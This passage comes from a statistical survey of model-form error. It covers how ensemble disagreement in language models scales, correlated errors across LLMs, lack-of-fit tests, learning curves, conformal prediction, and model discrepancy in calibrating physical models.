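Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how these parts change with model size. They collected ensembles of openly released language models, with 7 million to 671 billion parameters per member, and trained a family of small models that predict text one character at a time. They tested the models mainly on web text gathered in August 2026, to limit overlap with the training data. They scaled each measured disagreement up to what a very large ensemble would show.

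Both parts fell as models grew, and the invisible part fell faster in all six fitted families. In the fitted curves for the Delphi family, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 53%. The visible share therefore grew with model size. It was between about 5% and 15% in the measured ensembles of networks that differed only in their random seeds.

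Once the character models had each seen about 25 bytes of text per parameter, training on more text made little difference to their disagreement. The variance of an ordinary posterior would have shrunk in inverse proportion to the amount of data. This is further evidence that ensemble disagreement is not the parameter uncertainty of classical statistics.

The invisible part, unlike the visible part, depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is, and nobody knows the true value of this noise floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte from the way loss falls with model size. They considered values from 0.260 to 0.334, the upper limit being the lowest loss of any model they tested. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how the choice of noise floor affects the results for the smallest and largest Delphi ensembles.

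| Assumed noise floor, nats per byte | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.204 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

With a floor of 0.204, the visible share does not grow, and with a lower floor it would shrink. The claim that larger ensembles reveal a growing share of their error is therefore less certain than the finding that disagreement falls. Still, within the range considered, most of the error is invisible at every measured size. Even at a trillion parameters, the central extrapolations give a visible share of only 13% to 33%, depending on the family.

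Disagreement can still indicate where a model is likely to be wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's forecasts as a stand-in for the truth to estimate each ensemble's excess loss in many contexts. At the largest size in four public model families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in excess loss between contexts, while the entropy of one member's forecast explained 10% to 27%. For the character models, entropy explained more than disagreement at every size. A stronger model trained on similar text may share some of the ensemble's errors, and this test would miss those.

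### Members that share part of their training

Training several large networks from scratch is expensive, so developers sometimes train one network part of the way and then continue it several times with different orderings of the remaining data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their character models. They fitted the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent networks, as

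$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445},$$

where b/T is the fraction of training that the members share. For networks that branch halfway, the formula gives a loss of about 63%. This is an interpolation, but it is consistent with the measurements on either side. On held-out text, networks that shared an eighth of their training lost 28% to 34% of the disagreement, and those that shared five eighths lost 62% to 75%. A pair that branches halfway saves only a quarter of the training compute.

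Another method takes less compute. It freezes a trained network and trains several sets of small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters. Pairs of models made this way disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs branched from the same point with all their weights free to change. They look more certain mainly because they share the frozen weights.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to increase disagreement by rewarding a branch for differing from its parent network. With the largest reward that they tested at several sizes, disagreement rose to 2.3 to 2.7 times its earlier level. But the members' predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain from pooling. Disagreement rose because the members made more errors, and the pooled prediction hardly improved.

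### Several networks or one larger network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a larger single network can match an ensemble. Later theory mostly supports this for simple models. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) studies models that fit a penalized linear regression to randomly generated features. With a fixed total number of features and an optimal penalty, a single large model has the lowest error. Ensembles come close when each member has more features than there are training examples. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) reports that an ensemble of neural networks likewise performs about as well as one network with the same total number of parameters. The argument applies to any test distribution, so ensembles should not be especially robust to unfamiliar data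 either.

The visible share explains why small ensembles of language models usually have a higher loss than a single network with the same total number of parameters. In the fits by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, excess loss typically falls roughly as $N^{-0.25}$, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N removes about 16% of it. A pair of networks gets half the reduction in loss that a very large ensemble would, so it needs a visible share of about 32% to match a network twice the size. The measured shares were less than half of that, and most of the ensembles did have a higher loss than the larger network.

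Since the visible share seems to grow with size, ensembles should eventually win. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculated where this would happen for two model families, but the answer depends heavily on the noise floor:

| Comparison | Parameters per member at which a pair beats one network |
|---|---|
| Pythia, same total parameters and same training data | 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion |
| DataDecide, same training compute | 20 billion to 750 billion |

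In a direct test, two pooled DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a loss of 0.5594 nats per byte, compared with 0.5650 for a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. A 598-million-parameter model trained on more data, with the same compute as the pair, also had a loss of 0.5594. None of these models had finished its training schedule, so the result is weak evidence about networks that a developer had tuned for the comparison.

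Ensembles did better on specialized text such as chess games, music notation and formal proofs, where their members disagreed more. Many ensembles beat single networks on the same budget there. This conflicts with a theory of simpler models, which predicts the same result for any test data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Konwoo Kim and colleagues in which ensembles beat larger language models when developers reused the same training data many times and tuned the regularization. A single larger network may be the better choice for ordinary predictions, but a developer who wants to measure disagreement still needs several networks.

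### Models from different developers

If copies of one design share its errors, one could combine networks with different designs, training data or developers, but the extra variety seems to have added little disagreement in a comparison by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. They tested Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 language models of similar size, which differ in both training data and procedure. At a billion parameters, the fitted disagreement between the two families was 0.029 nats per byte, compared with 0.021 to 0.027 for networks that differed only in their random seeds. The families are not strictly comparable.

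Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models from many developers on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

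Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Agreement also rose with accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 74% of their shared errors. More accurate models are therefore not necessarily better checks on one another. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because accurate models mostly fail on those with a tempting wrong option or a mistaken answer key.

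Other researchers measured the correlation between models' errors directly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from 9 developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity in two ways. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi estimation, which means roughly estimating unfamiliar quantities.

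| Study and task | Error correlation, closely related models | Error correlation, less related models |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 within a family | 0.46 across families |
| Chen, harder multiple-choice questions | 0.40 within a family | 0.38 across families |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 within a family | 0.26 across families |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 within a family | 0.35 across families |
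| *Shared Item-Level Error*, Fermi estimates | 0.91 for repeated answers from one model | 0.59 for different models |

Mixing families lowered the correlation every time, but the reduction was small except where the alternative was asking one model repeatedly. The correlation limits how much averaging can help. If m errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of

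$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. For Fermi estimates, 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further answers could raise this above 1/0.59 ≈ 1.7. Thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1.

Forecasts of real events show even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and it cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of such a correlation can come from irreducible noise. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and each forecaster's probability is off by about 0.1, independently of the others. Their errors (forecast minus outcome) then have a correlation of 0.96, because they all face the same outcome. Human forecast errors contain this noise too, so it would not explain a gap between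 humans and models on the same questions.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives a partial counterexample. Over 62 tasks, the deviation scores of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12, while those of a group of other models correlated at 0.90 on average. With 62 tasks, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with true correlations from about −0.13 to 0.36. Models from the same two developers correlated at 0.74 in the forecasting study, so independence on one kind of task does not guarantee it on another.

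Choosing models for their diversity has had modest results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared its 200 most diverse ensembles with others of similar ability. Models in the diverse ensembles gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no difference.

A group of models often does no better than its best member, and one reason is that the models share errors. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026)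 tested voting on the outputs of programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Mixing models helped more than varying the programming language or the prompt, but the gain was less than half of what independent failures would have allowed, and no group beat the best single model.

Differences in ability are another reason. The identity for visible and invisible error guarantees only that a pool beats the average of its members. In the earlier example with a true probability of 0.8, the pool's excess loss was 0.088 nats, better than the two networks' average of 0.109 but much worse than the better network's 0.026.

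Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. The number of models that fail on a question could always be zero or two, in which case all three never fail at once, or always one or three, in which case they all fail on a quarter of the questions.

Chen measured joint failure for 67 models from 21 developers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. No vote or choice among the models' answers could have solved these 17 problems. Where the wrong answers also agree, as they often did in the multiple-choice tests, measuring disagreement among the models would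 not reveal the errors.

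## What data can show about model-form error

Comparing predictions with real outcomes reveals even errors that every model shares. The outcomes also contain noise, so the analyst has to work out how much of each prediction error comes from noise. Several checks do this, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the data.

### Repeated measurements

Repeated measurements of the outcome at the same input differ only because of noise, so their scatter gives the noise level without using any model. *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, describes the classical lack-of-fit test, which uses this fact.

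Suppose there are $n$ measurements at $n_u$ distinct inputs, with $n_i$ repeats at input $x_i$ and an average of $\bar y_i$ there. The model $f$ has $p$ parameters. The test computes two estimates of the noise variance:

$$\hat\sigma_r^2 = \frac{1}{n-n_u}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma_m^2 = \frac{1}{n_u-p}\sum_{i} n_i\,\big(\bar y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

When data include repeated measurements at the same inputs, a lack-of-fit test can compare two estimates of the noise variance. The first measures how far the repeats lie from their own averages, and the second measures how far those averages lie from the model's predictions. The ratio of the second to the first is close to 1 if the model is right, and misfit makes it larger. For Gaussian noise, the distribution of this ratio under a correct model is known, so the test can reject the model when the ratio exceeds the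 value it would exceed only 5% of the time by chance.

With a straight line fitted to the sine curve and five measurements at each of 50 evenly spaced inputs, the variance of the outcomes around the line is about 0.356, while the variance among repeated measurements at the same input is about 0.16. The difference of 0.196 is the approximation error, which the analyst can estimate without knowing that the curve is a sine. The table gives typical test results for the line and the cubic.

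| Fitted class | $\hat\sigma_r^2$ | $\hat\sigma_m^2$ | Ratio | Threshold for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.16 | 1.18 | 7.4 | about 1.4 |
| Cubic | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.15 | about 1.4 |

The test rejects the line but usually passes the cubic, whose approximation error is only 0.0044. With 50 distinct inputs, the cubic's typical ratio would reach the threshold at about 650 measurements, but misfit becomes the larger part of its reducible error at about 150. Between these sample sizes, the test usually fails to detect the misfit.

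The repeats must also reflect every source of noise. If a laboratory makes all five measurements on one afternoon, but results vary from day to day, the repeats understate the noise and the test counts the difference as model error. NIST also warns against using the test in place of plots of the residuals (the differences between the measurements and the model's predictions). As with the line through x², a plot shows where the model misses, which suggests what kind of curve to try next.

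### Noise and misfit without repeats

Without repeated observations at the same input, two explanations fit the data equally well. The outcomes may be noisy and scatter around a smooth curve, or they may lie exactly on a jagged curve, with no noise.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study intervals that contain the true average outcome at a new input with a promised probability, for every possible distribution of outcomes between 0 and 1. If the inputs are continuous, so that no value repeats, such an interval must also contain the new outcome itself with that probability. Since outcomes are noisy, the interval's width cannot shrink to zero, however large the sample.

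Chance repeats are enough to change this. If the inputs are spread evenly over M possible values, n observations contain about n²/(2M) pairs with the same input. With 10,000 possible values, 100 observations give about half a pair on average, and 1,000 give about 50. Lee and Barber show that the intervals can shrink once n² is much larger than M, even if most input values never appear in the data.

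Their method estimates the squared misfit at each repeated input as

$$\big(\bar y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 - \frac{s_i^2}{n_i},$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of the repeats. Suppose two measurements at x = π/2 give 0.9 and 1.5. Their average is 1.2 and their variance is 0.18. The fitted line gives 0.48, so the estimate is 0.52 − 0.09 = 0.43, while the true squared misfit there is 0.27. One pair gives a poor estimate, but the errors average out over many pairs.

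Without repeats, an analyst can assume the curve is smooth and treat neighbouring points as approximate repeats. If the curve's height changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, intervals for the average can shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, where d is the number of input variables. Halving their width takes 8 times as much data with one input variable and about 4,000 times as much with ten. The analyst has to know in advance how smooth the curve is, because no method can learn this from the data and keep the guarantee.

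Aubin and Leoni-Aubin (2010), in *A Simple Lack-of-Fit Test for Regression Models*, propose a test that needs no repeated outcomes at the same x and allows the amount of noise to vary. It sorts the points by x and finds the longest run of neighbours on the same side of a proposed curve. Among 250 points around a correct curve, the longest run is typically about 8. Near x = 1.3 the sine curve is 0.57 above the fitted line, so about 92% of the outcomes there lie above the line, and a run of 15 or more is likely somewhere in the data. The test relies on independent noise and on misfit that lasts over many neighbouring points, so it would miss a curve that rises and falls between one point and the next.

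### Held-out loss and the noise floor

An analyst who knows only that the line's held-out loss is 0.359 with 250 training examples cannot tell whether the line is a poor model or the outcomes are very noisy. If the analyst also knows that the noise variance is 0.16, they can attribute the remaining 0.199 to error that a better model or more data could remove.

The simplest case is a surrogate model of a nearly noise-free simulation, like the interatomic potentials that Swinburne and Perez studied. Nearly all the held-out error is then reducible, and if there are many more training examples than parameters, nearly all of it comes from model form.

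In classification, the noise floor is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, called the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it without using a classifier, from "soft labels", the probabilities that each case belongs to a class. If one image has a probability of 0.9 of showing a cat and another has 0.6, the best possible guesses are wrong 10% and 40% of the time, and the floor for the two is their average, 25%.

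In practice nobody knows these probabilities. An analyst can estimate them by asking several people to label each case and using the fraction who choose each class, but the resulting floor can be wrong in either direction. Three labels can never split evenly, so for a case that is truly 50–50 the estimated error averages 25% instead of 50%. The floor is then too low, and the model looks worse than it is. The estimate can also be too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports an estimated floor above the test error of a real neural network, which is impossible for a true floor and would make the reducible error negative.

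Uncertainty in the noise floor also limits how small a misfit the subtraction can detect. In the lack-of-fit example, the 250 measurements determine the noise variance to within about 0.016, which is nearly four times the cubic's approximation error. Reducing that uncertainty to half the approximation error would take more than 10,000 repeats. The lack-of-fit test is more sensitive because it averages the repeats at each input before comparing them with the curve.

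### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how held-out loss changes as the training set grows. For the line fitted to the sine curve, the loss is about 0.371 with 50 examples and 0.359 with 250, and it levels off at 0.356. If the floor is 0.16, levelling off at 0.356 indicates that more data of the same kind won't bring the loss down to the floor.

*SC3* (2026) applies this to four models that predict how well molecules dissolve in various solvents. It fits each model's typical error with the formula

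$$\mathrm{RMSE}(N) = aN^{-b} + c,$$

where N is the number of training rows and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The fitted values of c were 0.28 to 0.77 above the noise level estimated from repeated laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means a tenfold difference in solubility. Most of the models came close to their own limits with 28,000 to 217,000 rows.

*SC3* concludes that the problem lies in how the models represent molecules, not in the amount of data. The claim about data is better supported than the claim about representation. Repeated measurements of a molecule show how much noise remains when the molecule's identity is known exactly. The gap between this noise and the models' error therefore includes both any information missing from the molecule's numerical description and any failure to use that description well.

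A flat learning curve is much weaker evidence of model-form error when there is no noise estimate. *SPARC* (2026) fits a learning curve to 160 measurements of how quickly catalysts dissolve. The fitted curve levels off at a score of −0.031, with an interval that includes zero, and *SPARC* attributes this to the choice of inputs and model family. But the curve would look the same if the recorded inputs were unrelated to the outcome. *SPARC* also notes that the limit is an extrapolation, since no training set had more than 128 records.

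The formula for the curve is itself a choice of model class. Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed the evidence in *The Shape of Learning Curves* and found that many learning curves follow a power law or an exponential, but that no formula fits them all. Some predictors get worse with more data. The value of c therefore has its own model-form uncertainty, which is greatest when the data stop well before the curve flattens.

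Learning curves are easiest to interpret when the data have almost no noise. *Ab initio machine learning in chemical compound space* (2020) describes this case for models trained on quantum-chemistry calculations. As training data are added, the error of a small neural network soon levels off above zero, and noise can't be the reason.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

Another approach is to ask whether the fitted model could have produced the data. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and computes a summary of it. The analyst repeats this many times and checks whether the same summary of the real data falls within the simulated range.

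The result depends on the summary being compared. Suppose an observer of the coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails has settled on a model of a fair coin with independent tosses. In 100 tosses, the simulated data contain 50 heads, give or take about 5, and the real data contain exactly 50, so the model passes. But the simulated data switch between heads and tails about 50 times, give or take 5, while the real data switch 99 times, which shows that the model is wrong.

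The same happens with the line through the sine curve if the analyst estimates the noise from the residuals. Simulated data sets then have a residual variance of about 0.356, as do the real data, because the fitted noise variance includes the misfit. But the correlation between neighbouring residuals reveals the problem. With 250 points, it is about 0.196/0.356 = 0.55 in the real data and within about 0.06 of zero in most simulated data. The most useful summaries measure features of the data that the model cannot match by adjusting its parameters.

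Formal tests of fit can miss model-form error in similar ways. *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) concerns models of yes-or-no outcomes for members of groups, such as patients in hospitals. In simulations where the fitted model lacked a quadratic term, the test rejected the model over 90% of the time when the term's coefficient was 0.10, but only 7.4% of the time when it was 0.02, barely more than the test's false alarm rate of 5%. When the model left out a level of grouping, such as the regions that contain the hospitals, the test rarely rejected it, however strong the grouping was.

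### Predicting the errors

Most of these checks give a verdict on the model as a whole. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, instead estimate the error at each input. They record a model's errors on examples that it was not trained on, and then train a second model to predict those errors from the input. If $e(x)$ is the predicted error and $a(x)$ is an estimate of the noise, then

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

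estimates the reducible error at x, including both misfit and parameter error. At x = π/2 the line's squared error averages 0.16 + 0.27 = 0.43, so u is 0.27. Near x = 2.35, where the line crosses the sine curve, u is about zero.

Lahlou and colleagues distinguish three situations for the noise:

- If the process has no noise, a(x) is zero.
- If the analyst can measure the outcome repeatedly at an input, the variance of the repeats estimates a(x).
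- If the noise is unknown, the analyst can set a(x) to zero and treat e(x) as an upper bound on the reducible error. This is good enough for ranking inputs if the noise is about the same everywhere.

The second model's class can also be wrong. The line's squared misfit is the same at x and −x, so if the second model were also a straight line, it would predict an error of 0.356 everywhere. Its estimate of reducible error would be right on average but would not show where the errors are.

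Lahlou and colleagues focus mainly on systems that choose which data to collect next. Such a system can test its main model on each new point before adding the point to the training set, so it needs no separate held-out data. However, the main model changes every time it is retrained, so the errors measured earlier become outdated. They therefore give the second model extra information, such as the number of training points near x and the main model's own uncertainty estimate. In their experiments, the input alone was not sufficient.

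They argue that misfit matters especially for these systems because a neural network can reduce its bias when it receives more examples from regions where its errors are large. Jiménez and colleagues accept that methods that predict the loss are robust to model bias, but see the need to train and maintain a second model as the main drawback of these methods.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not try to separate noise from misfit. It turns any predictor into one that gives intervals with a guaranteed rate of success. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version, called split conformal prediction:

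1. Fit a predictor, by any method, to one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes in the other part, which has $n_1$ examples, and record the size of each miss.
3. To cover a fraction 1 − α of new outcomes, multiply 1 − α by $n_1 + 1$ and round up to get a whole number k. Find the k-th smallest miss.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus that miss.

Suppose the nine misses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, and the analyst wants 80% coverage. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest miss is 0.9. If the predictor gives 2.0 for a new case, the interval is 1.1 to 2.9.

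The guarantee holds because the new case's miss is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. For 95% coverage, k would be 10, but the list has only nine misses, so the interval would be infinite. A finite interval at that level requires at least 19 held-out examples.

This argument requires only that the new case and the held-out cases come from the same distribution. It holds whether the model class is right or wrong, but a wrong class makes the intervals wider. With plenty of data, 90% intervals extend 0.66 on each side of the true sine curve and 0.97 on each side of the straight line. Noisier outcomes would also widen the intervals, so their width does not reveal the cause. Jiménez and colleagues therefore regard conformal prediction as complementing, not replacing, estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

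### Coverage at a single input

The guarantee holds on average over all new cases. In Barber and colleagues' example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how much a drug should lower their blood pressure, and 95% of the ranges are correct. The ranges could still all be wrong for patients under 25, as long as those for older patients are right more than 95% of the time.

The line through the sine curve has this problem. Its 90% intervals have the same width everywhere, but the misfit varies.

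| x | Distance between the line and the curve | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 1.3 | 0.57 | 84% |
| π | 0.95 | 52% |

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no informative method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution. If the inputs are continuous, any method with this guarantee for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because the data contain no observation at exactly the new input, so they cannot rule out a sudden jump there.

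Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Intervals with 99.5% coverage overall are a crude solution. Even if every miss fell in one such group, the misses would be at most 0.5% / 10% = 5% of its cases. They proved that no method can do substantially better than this kind of solution. For Gaussian noise, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and the difference is greater for distributions with heavier tails.

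The result depends on requiring a guarantee for every possible group. If the analyst chooses a few groups in advance, running the procedure separately in each one gives a valid guarantee for each. In the sine example, if the sixth of the inputs farthest from zero form a separate group, the intervals there extend 1.19 on each side, compared with 0.91 elsewhere, and coverage at x = π rises from 52% to 72%. Coverage is 90% on average within each group, but still not at each input.

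Barber and colleagues also give a method for larger collections of groups, such as all sets of patients similar to some given patient. The method produces useful intervals as long as the collection is simple enough for the sample size. Researchers are still looking for guarantees between the average and the individual case, for example in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025).

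### Whether a spread of forecasts can include model error

Researchers call the set of forecasts from a posterior or an ensemble a second-order distribution. In 2026, they disagreed about how much to trust its spread. Jiménez and colleagues argue that the spread can never include model error, because calculating that error would require the true probabilities. They conclude that a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty is impossible.

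Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a property called epistemic calibration that can be tested with data. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among all cases for which it gives the same set of probabilities, the event happens as often as the average of the set predicts. Hoarau proves that this holds exactly when the variance of the probabilities in the set equals their average squared distance from the observed frequency.

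Suppose two networks give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 for a group of cases, so their variance is 0.01. If the event happens in 60% of the cases, the average squared distance between the two forecasts and that frequency is also 0.01, and the model passes. If it happens in 80%, the distance is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05. The excess of 0.04 is the squared error of the average forecast, by the same identity as for the ten oil forecasts.

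To test a real model, Hoarau groups held-out cases with similar sets of probabilities and averages the difference between the two quantities. On simulated data with a straight boundary between two classes, a Bayesian logistic regression, which assumes such a boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated. On small photographs, where that assumption fails, it had the second-largest error of the six methods for which the test was designed. A check on model form should produce this pattern. One weakness is that the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Dividing each member's probabilities into five ranges gives 25 groups for two networks and almost 10 million for ten, so the analyst has to merge groups.

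Hoarau describes the two positions as complementary, saying that the uncertainty "globally cannot" be estimated but that models "locally can" be trusted. Here "locally" refers to a group of cases with the same forecasts, not to a single input. Suppose an event has a probability of 90% for half of the inputs and 10% for the other half, and every member of an ensemble always predicts 50%. The event happens half the time and the members agree, so the model passes the test with no reported epistemic uncertainty, even though every forecast is wrong by 40 percentage points.

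Hoarau also proves that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread contains no information about the outcome beyond what the average forecast gives. This supports Jiménez and colleagues on the main point. The test can detect some bias, but only because it uses held-out outcomes.

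## What data cannot show: confounding and extrapolation

Held-out outcomes reveal errors only at the inputs where outcomes were measured, and only in the prediction as a whole. They cannot show how much a wrong parameter value compensates for a wrong model form, because different combinations of the two can give the same predictions. Two explanations are confounded when they fit the available data equally well. Confounded explanations often disagree outside the range of the data, as the five temperature models did for the Challenger launch at 31 °F.

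### A machine with friction

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, uses an example called the simple machine. A machine turns an amount of effort x into an amount of work y. Without losses, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. Friction reduces the real output to

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65x}{1 + 0.05x},$$

so an effort of 4 produces 2.17 units of work instead of 2.60. An analyst who leaves out friction fits the line y = βx to noisy measurements. The table gives the estimates of β, with their standard deviations in brackets.

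| Measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

For x from 0.1 to 4, the estimate is 3 standard deviations from the true value of 0.65 with 11 measurements and 6.6 with 91, so more data make the analyst more confident in a wrong value.

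The limit of the slope estimate depends on where the analyst measures. The least-squares slope of a line through the origin is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². With unlimited data, this is an average of the machine's actual efficiency, 0.65/(1 + 0.05x), weighted by x². Measurements at high x, where friction is worst, therefore count most.

The misfit is also hard to see. The standard deviations in the table imply noise of about 0.25 per measurement, while the best line is never more than 0.1 from the true curve between 0.1 and 4. A lack-of-fit test with 50 distinct inputs would need roughly 900 measurements to detect the misfit 80% of the time. Even so, the line's forecast at x = 6 is clearly wrong. The machine produces 3.00, but the line's forecast is 3.43 with a standard deviation of 0.07 after 91 measurements, and 3.39 with unlimited data.

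The straight line through the sine curve had the same kind of error, but its slope did not stand for anything real. O'Hagan distinguishes tuning parameters, which analysts adjust only to make a model fit better, from physical parameters, whose true values they want to know. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) gives a medical example, a model of blood flow and pressure whose two parameters are the resistance of the arteries and their ability to stretch. It notes that doctors can use the estimates to direct treatment for high blood pressure, and that simplified models give biased estimates if the analyst ignores what the models leave out.

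O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The analyst's formula has the wrong shape for the cooling. Fitted to 91 early measurements, it gives a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the true peak is 12.2. Measurements over a longer period bring the estimated peak to 11.9, but they also move the estimated initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8, further from its true value of 10.

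### Adding an unknown discrepancy

In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding the model's error to the equation as an unknown function δ, called the model discrepancy. For the simple machine, measurement i is then

$$z_i = \beta x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where ε is noise and δ has a Gaussian process prior with mean zero. The prior says that the discrepancy is smooth and equally likely to be positive or negative.

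Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested this on the machine. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer concentrated on a wrong value as the data increased, but it still missed 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data were correct and improved with more data. More measurements between 0 and 4 did not improve predictions at x = 6, and predictions further out were worse.

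For any β, adding the discrepancy δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx to βx reproduces the machine's output exactly. The table shows three such combinations of β and δ. Its last column assumes that the discrepancy has returned to zero by x = 6, as the prior implies far from the data.

| β | Line at x = 4 | Discrepancy at x = 4 | Sum at x = 4 | Forecast at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 2.00 | +0.17 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
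| 0.565 | 2.26 | −0.09 | 2.17 | 3.39 |
| 0.650 | 2.60 | −0.43 | 2.17 | 3.90 |

The measurements determine the sum of the line and the discrepancy, so interpolation works, but β remains uncertain because many divisions of that sum fit the data. The true efficiency gives the worst of the three forecasts at x = 6 because the forecast there leaves out friction. The forecast from β = 0.5 is correct at x = 6 only by coincidence, and at x = 10 it gives 5.0 when the machine produces 4.3.

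A simplified calculation shows why more data do not narrow the estimate of β. Suppose the analyst knows the output at x = 4 exactly, has no prior opinion about β, and gives the discrepancy there a standard deviation of 0.2. Then β = (2.17 − δ)/4, which has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.05. This standard deviation comes entirely from the assumed size of the discrepancy. Measurements at other values of x help a little because δ is smooth, but values of β that need small discrepancies of both signs are still more probable under the prior. With β = 0.65 the discrepancy is negative everywhere, which is unlikely under this prior.

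The discrepancy is also partly a convenience. The *Discussion* in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, says that it has no "true" value and is a simple way to represent a complicated difference between a model and reality.

### Knowledge from outside the data

O'Hagan and Brynjarsdottir then added to the prior what an engineer would know about friction. With no effort there is no loss, so δ(0) = 0. They also assumed that losses are negligible for very small efforts, so δ has zero slope at x = 0, and that δ is decreasing at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. With this realistic prior, they recovered the true efficiency.

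The conditions at zero provide much of the constraint on β. If the discrepancy and its slope are both zero at x = 0, β must equal the slope of the real curve there, which is 0.65. An estimate of that slope depends on the data at small x and on the assumed smoothness of the curve. The two negative-slope conditions rule out explanations in which the machine gains work from friction.

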